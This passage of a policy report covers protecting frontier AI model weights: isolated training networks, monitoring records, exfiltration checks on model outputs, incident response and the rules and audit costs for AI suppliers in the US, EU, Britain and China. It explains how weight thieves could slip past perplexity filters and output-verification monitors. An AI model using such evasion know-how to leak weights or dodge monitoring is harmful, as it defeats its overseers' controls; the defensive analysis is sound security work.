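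The delay from screening is acceptable for documents collected months before training. It would severely limit a model that has to search the web, because every page would have to be screened before the model could read it.

Emergency updates face the same delay, but isolation makes some of them less urgent. An outsider can't directly reach a flawed server on the isolated network, so the company has time to test the fix. It can't wait as long to repair the machines that screen incoming data, because hostile files reach them first. A company could prepare a fast route for these repairs and stop accepting new data until they are finished, while training continues. A public service that stopped accepting data would cut off its customers.

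Constant access is the hardest commercial requirement to meet, as it was for RAND's isolated inference design. The isolated network has no publicly accessible machines, so a company can't use it to sell a protected model over the internet. Even internal users may notice more interruptions, because each line between sites stops if either of its two encryption devices fails. If each device works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the line will be down for about 17 hours a year, compared with about nine if it depended on only one device. The Task Force hasn't decided how to provide backups for these devices.

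### What perimeter inspection misses

Companies usually inspect traffic where their network meets the internet. FAI points out that during training, most traffic flows between accelerators inside the network, over links that have no points where security tools can inspect or block data. A single Nvidia Blackwell GPU can exchange 1.8 TB a second with neighbouring GPUs, nearly the size of the 2 TB model. Accelerators can also write directly to one another's memory, so the data may never pass through software on the servers.

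Inspecting traffic at the network boundary can still detect theft of model weights, because the weights have to leave. It is much less useful against sabotage, because an intruder who altered a model's updates as they passed between chips might never send anything out.

An operator can instead record the events around this traffic from the management zone. Useful records include:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
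|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Who used which accelerators, and for how long | Harmful code inside an approved job |
| Power use | Accelerators working when no job is scheduled | What the accelerators are calculating |
| Management commands | Unexpected restarts, firmware changes or new accounts | Harmful commands from an authorised administrator |
| Access to weights | A new program or person opening a checkpoint | Theft by a program that normally loads the weights |
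| Outgoing data | A server sending more than its work requires | Small leaks hidden in normal answers |

These records are most useful in combination. If the schedule shows 1,000 accelerators idle overnight but the electricity meters show heavy use, someone may be running a secret job, or the schedule may be wrong. An intruder who controlled the management plane could alter the schedule to hide the job, so the meters should report to a separate system, and the operator should keep copies of all logs where its ordinary administrators can't change them.

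Power readings alone are much less informative. Scher and Thiergart think that if a state were trying to deceive the observer, it would be difficult to tell from power readings what kind of work a chip is doing. It would be easier if inspectors could temporarily see the code and learn what the power use of genuine jobs looks like. A company monitoring its own training already knows what its jobs should look like.

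### Checking whether the model wrote the answer

A public service's cap on outgoing data is too high to stop a theft, so it needs better monitoring of its answers. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes having a language model measure how surprising each answer is. Stolen data sent as long strings of numbers would stand out. The filter could leave a gigabyte a day unchecked, since 2 TB would take 2,000 days to leak at that rate. But a thief who hid the data in natural-sounding sentences could get past it.

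*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a stronger check. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. If the service generates its random numbers from a known starting value, a separate trusted server can repeat the calculation and check whether it gives the same token. Anyone hiding data in an answer has to change some of the tokens.

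Small differences between chips sometimes change a token without any tampering, so the checker has to estimate which differences are plausible. In the best result from tests on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers without being detected, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. This slows a theft at least 200-fold. In the paper's example, a 1 TB model that would leak in about a day without the check would take more than 200 days with it.

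The same improvement would extend the time needed to steal the public service's weights from six days to about three years, or to 72 days if the thief compressed them sixteenfold. That may be long enough for the company to discover the intrusion in another way. Checking an answer also takes less server time than writing it, because the server can process all the answer's tokens at once instead of one after another.

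This is the most encouraging measured result for public services, but the tests used models far smaller than the largest commercial ones. The trusted server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the company has to protect from the same intruder. And the check can't detect a leak if the model itself reveals the information as part of its normal behaviour, because the trusted server would produce the same answer.

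### When to stop a training run

After an alarm, security staff usually want to disconnect the affected machines. FAI warns that the value of lost computing time complicates this decision in a training cluster. If the $4 billion cost of 100,000 accelerators is spread over five years, each day they stand idle costs about $2.2 million, not counting electricity, staff or the delay to the model.

If a one-day stop would prevent a theft costing the company $200 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real theft is above about 1 per cent. But if false alarms stopped the cluster five times a month, they would cost $11 million a month, and managers would soon press the security team to ignore warnings.

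If the company suspects theft, it can often close the outgoing connection instead of shutting down the accelerators. This causes little disruption in an isolated training cluster, where no customers are waiting for answers, so isolation makes some incidents easier to handle. The company would still have to check for other ways data could leave, such as the management network.

Suspected sabotage is harder to handle because continuing could waste computing time on a damaged model. The company could pause the run, preserve the latest checkpoint and repeat a few earlier steps on machines it trusts. If the results matched within the normal variation between chips, it could resume and keep checking samples. Restarting a suspicious server would erase its memory, including any evidence of what an intruder did, so staff should copy the memory first if they can.

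An intruder may go unnoticed for weeks. If someone began altering the training data 30 days ago, every checkpoint since then is suspect, and repeating those 30 days would cost about $66 million in computing time. Operators therefore need to keep some older checkpoints. Whoever has the authority to stop a run for an urgent update should also be able to stop it for a suspected intrusion.

### Logs and tenants' privacy

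Monitoring is simplest when one company owns the machines, the model and the data. In a shared data centre, a log detailed enough to reveal an attack may also contain a tenant's secrets. For example, the check on a model's answers needs the full question and answer, so if a hospital sent patients' notes to the service, a second server would read them too.

Confidential computing can hide a tenant's content from the operator, but it also disables some measurements that help detect faults and intruders. A checker could instead run in its own trusted execution environment and report only a suspicion score, though the tenant and the model owner would both have to approve its code. The operator also couldn't repeat the calculations of a tenant's private model unless the tenant gave the checker a copy.

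Operators can avoid much of the conflict between isolation and monitoring by recording how many accelerators a tenant used, how much power they drew and how much data the tenant sent out, without recording the content. A competitor who saw even these records might infer from a sudden rise in a drug company's computing that the company had found something promising. Contracts should therefore state what the operator records, who can read the records and when the operator deletes them. Checking a customer's identity doesn't require access to the content either.

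### Isolating only the research systems

Defenders of isolation can reply that a company could develop its most capable models on an air-gapped network and serve older or smaller ones from ordinary data centres. Researchers would still have a powerful model to work with, and customers' existing service would not change.

The main difficulty is that most developers eventually sell their best models. If a company isolated a model for four months and then released it to the public, the weights would move to a much more exposed site. The air gap would have protected the company's lead during those months, but it wouldn't stop a state from stealing the model after that. Isolation is most valuable for models the company never intends to release, and for unfinished research that outsiders can't yet use.

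An isolated system must also be large enough to be useful. If researchers have to keep moving files between it and their ordinary computers, they will ask for exceptions, and each exception weakens the isolation. The company would do better to isolate a whole project, including its data, tools and staff, than to isolate only the weights.

A trial could measure how much isolation slows research. A laboratory could randomly assign 40 similar projects to an isolated network with an enclave for model weights or to its ordinary systems for six months. It would record how many experiments each group completed, how long researchers waited for data and code approvals, how quickly staff installed urgent fixes, and how often people asked for exceptions. An independent team would also try to smuggle a dummy file the size of the model out of both systems.

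If the isolated projects completed at least 90 per cent as many experiments and the dummy file stayed inside, a company developing a very dangerous model would have little excuse for refusing isolation. If they completed only half as many, few companies would accept it unless their competitors had to do the same.

Public services need a different trial. A company could record its outgoing traffic for a month, compress the answers, check them against the model and set the lowest cap its customers would tolerate. The independent team would then try to leak the dummy file through the answers. The company could rely on the cap and the monitoring only if its staff repeatedly caught the team well before a compressed copy of the model could have left.

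## Who should set, check and pay for the controls

Companies currently make most of their own security decisions, such as how fast data can leave their networks and which employees to vet. Under the SL5 draft, they would also approve their own buildings. Governments could instead write the rules, send inspectors, or pay for protection that companies wouldn't buy.

### The case for leaving security to operators

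A developer that has spent $200 million training a model has good reason to guard it. The largest developers can also afford better security engineers than most regulators can, and they know their own systems. An official who has never run a training cluster might require automatic logouts that cause a supercomputer's jobs to hang.

Technology also changes faster than rules. A rule written for Nvidia's Hopper chips could not have required encrypted links between accelerators, which arrived only with the next generation. Regulators can take years to catch up. In their RAND study of security rules, Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the US government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

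Fixed rules are hardest on small companies, which need written plans and regular assessments but often have no security department to produce them. Many businesses with fewer than 50 employees told researchers that such rules keep them out of defence work. In AI, strict rules could shield the largest developers from competition and slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Detailed rules can also encourage staff to do no more than complete a checklist.

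### The losses that fall on other people

Much of the harm from a theft, such as damage to national security or to competitors, would fall on people outside the company, so IAPS expects companies to spend too little on security.

Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so the developer can go on selling access while a foreign state uses the copy in its weapons programme or gives it to its own AI companies. If the state keeps the copy secret, the developer may lose no customers.

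Suppose a theft would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $2 billion. A security programme costing $15 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a theft by two percentage points. On average, it would save the developer $4 million a year, so the board would have a sound financial reason to reject it. The average saving for everyone, including the developer, would be $44 million a year, almost three times the programme's cost.

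Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that delays a model to improve its security can lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic gives a similar reason for not promising to reach SL4 unilaterally. A common rule would remove this disadvantage among the companies it covered.

For this reason, companies will probably spend too little, but regulators wouldn't necessarily choose the right measures. Nobody knows how large the losses to people outside the company would be. As Mitch and colleagues point out, there is little record of AI security failures seriously harming the public, so the case for strict rules depends on how dangerous policymakers expect future models to be.

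### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared seven sets of US security rules, covering chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards, classified contracts and other sensitive defence information. They also drew on FedRAMP and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

They concluded that rules work less well when any of four elements is weak:

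| Element | What it involves | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | Legal authority, expertise and enough staff | The office that enforces health-privacy rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose |
| Security requirements | Clear standards for systems, data and buildings | The electricity industry's own standards left out some recognised cybersecurity practices |
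| Verification | Audits, reports and tests | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received payment-card certificates |
| Enforcement | Fines, bad publicity, or loss of contracts or licences | Some electricity companies did not fully follow the grid's standards while these were voluntary; Congress authorised penalties in 2005 |

Even an established scheme can lapse. The legal authority for the chemical-plant rules expired in 2023, and the government can no longer enforce them.

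The study found no single best kind of rule. A rule requiring a perimeter fence may suit a remote factory, but door locks would better protect a chemistry building in the middle of a university campus. A rule that sets only a goal suits both places, but someone has to judge whether each site meets it. For AI, the study suggests fixed rules for basic controls and stated goals for harder tasks, such as stopping a foreign state from copying model weights.

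Mitch and colleagues could not determine which rules make an industry most secure, because too little information about companies' security is public. Their findings are therefore better evidence about how to make companies follow rules than about whether those rules stop spies. The researchers also interviewed few current employees of AI laboratories.

### RAND's four options for AI

The study proposes four ways to govern AI security and rates each one:

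| Option | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval for companies that sell AI to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Under government-enforced standards, Congress would pass a law giving a regulator power over developers of high-risk models. In RAND's example, a developer that used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model would need a plan to withstand state attackers. Government teams would test its defences by trying to break in, and the developer would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2 per cent of yearly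 revenue.

A threshold based on computation is easy to apply, but the regulator would have to keep lowering it as training methods improve.

The second option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. It would have to close a gap in the current system. Agencies can use several frontier models through approved clouds even though the developers are not required to apply the full set of controls to their own development systems. A thief could copy the weights from those systems instead of the approved cloud.

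An industry group would know which rules were practical, but it might weaken them to attract members. It would also need to name members that failed to follow the rules, which could discourage others from joining. Under self-regulation, the government would share intelligence and help companies test their defences and vet their staff, without imposing a common standard.

The ratings are RAND's judgements. The "high" ratings for government enforcement are realistic only if Congress gives the regulator enough staff and protects that staffing from later budget cuts.

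### The law for the Pentagon's AI suppliers

Congress has chosen something close to RAND's second option, but only for companies that supply the Department of Defense. Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the department to write a framework for the physical and cyber security of the AI systems it acquires, and to use its contract rules to make suppliers follow that framework.

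U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop an AI system, so it extends to the development systems that FedRAMP can leave out. It applies to any company that has an agreement with the Department of Defense to develop, deploy, store or host such a system.

Suppose a developer sells the Pentagon a model and stores the weights with a cloud operator in a rented building. The law covers the developer, and the cloud operator too if it has its own agreement with the Pentagon. The landlord probably has no such agreement, so the rules would apply to its guards and doors only if the Pentagon required suppliers to pass the rules on to their subcontractors.

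Section 1513 uses parts of both the civilian and the classified approach. The department must draw on NIST's publications as far as feasible. But for the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a category that includes classified computers. The department must also weigh the benefits of new requirements against any slowdown in AI development.

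The law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Its only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when a progress report to Congress was due, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The department doesn't have to publish that report, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the work has gone.

Other sections of the act could produce useful guidance. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the department's own AI systems and a review, which was due by 31 August. Section 6601 requires the director of the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon could use this guidance too.

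President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, the order explicitly rejects the idea that security requires a new licensing regime for AI development. Section 1513 remains in force, because a president can't repeal a law by executive order. The order's objection to licensing also doesn't cover a security condition in a contract, which isn't a general licence to develop AI. But this administration is unlikely to support RAND's strictest option, which would let a regulator halt training at a company that repeatedly broke the rules.

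### The suspended audits

Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI framework on its existing frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under CMMC, defence contractors have to prove that they follow security rules that already apply to them. They began by assessing themselves in November 2025. From 10 November 2026, many would have needed a certificate from a private assessor, and government assessments would have followed a year later.

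On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended both later stages. The Pentagon's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) argued that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments but only about 100 assessors could provide them (DefenseScoop, *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*). *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) had already reported experts' calls for thousands of assessors.

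Summit 7 disputes the shortage in *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?* It counted enough qualified people in April 2026 for about 255 assessment teams. Both counts could be right if some assessment companies run several teams. But if 100,000 companies needed an audit and each team completed one a week, the work would take nearly eight years. Summit 7 also disputes how many companies would have needed an audit in the second stage.

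The Pentagon told its contracting officers to remove requirements for private and government assessments from new solicitations, and later from existing contracts (Byte Back, 2026). It can still inspect selected contractors. Contractors must still protect sensitive data, and they can be sued for defrauding the government if they make false claims about their security (Morgan Lewis, *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements but Cybersecurity Obligations Remain*, 2026).

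By September, the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many responses came from contractors, which had an interest in avoiding the audits. A task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

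The Pentagon can still write security rules for AI suppliers, but it no longer has a working system of independent audits to check that suppliers follow them. CMMC also took about six years to go from its first law to its first contracts. At that pace, the AI rules would reach contracts in late 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

### Rules in California, Europe, Britain and China

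A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum level of protection.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of RAND's highest threshold. The duty began in August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission can fine providers from August 2026, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

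The EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must say which attackers they intend to stop, including non-state outsiders and insiders. For unreleased weights, it requires encryption, a register of every device and location that stores them, and background checks on people who could gain access. A March 2025 draft made RAND's SL3 the minimum, but the final version lets each company set its own goal. Most of the large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

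The EU duty can apply to a model sold in Europe even if its weights are stored in Texas. It may not apply to models that a company never puts on the market, including powerful models kept for internal research, for which the case for strict security is strongest.

Britain's code for AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, is also voluntary. A bill introduced that November would put most commercial data centres of at least 1 megawatt under a regulator and require them to report serious incidents. Unlike the EU's duty on model providers, it would cover landlords, but its main purpose is to keep essential services running.

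China grades computer networks on five levels, according to the harm an attack could do. Operators register networks at level 2 and above with the police, and must have those at level 3 and above tested regularly by an approved organisation. The scheme has no special level for AI models, but it shows that a government can grade systems itself and leave much of the testing to others.

### What certification and secure construction cost

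A private CMMC assessment costs a small company $30,000 to $50,000, according to PreVeil, which sells compliance software to defence contractors. New computer systems and paperwork cost extra. The Pentagon cited an estimate of more than $7 billion a year for all affected small and medium-sized businesses, or about $70,000 each if there are 100,000 of them. Summit 7 rejects another government figure of $600,000 per company.

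The cost of FedRAMP approval is harder to estimate. For GAO's 2024 review, cloud companies and agencies gave estimates ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Delays also led some agencies to use cloud services that had no approval. The agency that runs FedRAMP said in 2025 that it had cut the average wait for a final decision from more than a year to about five weeks. Those figures leave out the time a company spends preparing, but the drop shows that a backlog needn't be permanent.

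Public figures for the cost of secure buildings are scarce and hard to compare. The White House's renovation of its Situation Room, completed in 2023, cost $50 million, or about $100,000 per square metre. That price included screens, electronics and digging beneath an old building, so it would be a poor guide to the cost of a server hall.

Fixing security flaws once construction has begun can take much longer than building securely from the start. The United States began a new embassy building in Moscow in 1979 and stopped work in 1985 after finding listening devices in the structure. It later replaced the top floors with secure ones, and the building opened in 2000.

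For an AI company, delay would probably cost more than materials. Suppose stronger walls, shielding and alarms added $100 million to a hall with $4 billion of accelerators. If approval took six months longer than planned and the accelerators stood idle, the company would lose about $400 million of their useful life. It could have the accelerators delivered later, but would still lose half a year of training. Inspectors could reduce the risk of delay by approving the design before construction and checking each stage as workers finish it.

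### Self-assessment, private audit or government inspection

Self-assessment costs little and can start immediately, but it has a poor record. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of defence contractors that had declared themselves compliant and found failures as basic as missing multifactor login. Health regulators found similar gaps when they started auditing. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that contractors' self-assessed scores were at a record high in August 2026, but that contractors themselves doubted them. These cases are strong evidence against letting a company certify its own SL5 building.

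Private auditors are more independent, and their number can grow with demand. The Cyber AB, which accredits CMMC assessors, calls its market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy". But an auditor has a reason to be lenient with a company that pays it. Private auditors also seldom know which methods foreign intelligence services are using. Davies also objects that CMMC concentrates too much on a company's condition at a single moment.

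Government inspectors can have access to secret intelligence, and the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA already test some defence contractors' security free of charge. The usual difficulty is staffing. At one point, the US health department had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

Frontier AI is a much smaller industry. If ten developers had five important sites each, 60 inspectors in teams of six could spend four weeks at every site twice a year, assuming each team spent 40 weeks a year on inspections. At $250,000 per inspector, this would cost $15 million a year. The inspectors would need clearances because they would learn the weaknesses of the country's most valuable data centres. No inspector should know every site.

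The level of checking can depend on the attacker the controls are meant to stop. Self-assessment is reasonable at SL1 and SL2, with occasional spot checks and penalties for false statements. At SL3, private auditors could do most of the checking, preferably chosen by someone other than the company they audit. At SL4 and SL5, where the threat is a foreign state, the government should inspect the site and try to break in.

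### Dividing the bill

Companies should pay for protection against criminals and ordinary insiders, because those attacks hurt companies most and companies can afford it. There is a case for public funding when protection costs more than it saves the company. In the earlier example, the $15 million programme saved the developer $4 million a year, so a yearly subsidy of $11 million would cover the difference. A real company would have an incentive to understate its savings to get a larger subsidy.

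The government can avoid some of this bargaining by providing services, such as break-in tests and help with vetting staff, instead of cash. IAPS also wants governments to fund research into problems that no single operator can solve, including how to stop accelerators from leaking signals. This research would help every operator, including small companies that could not pay for it themselves.

If the Pentagon demands stronger protection than a supplier's other customers need, it should expect to pay for it through higher contract prices. Approved space in a shared facility could be cheaper for a small supplier than its own building. A developer that takes public money for a secure hall should have to admit government inspectors without notice, so that taxpayers can be confident they got the security they paid for.
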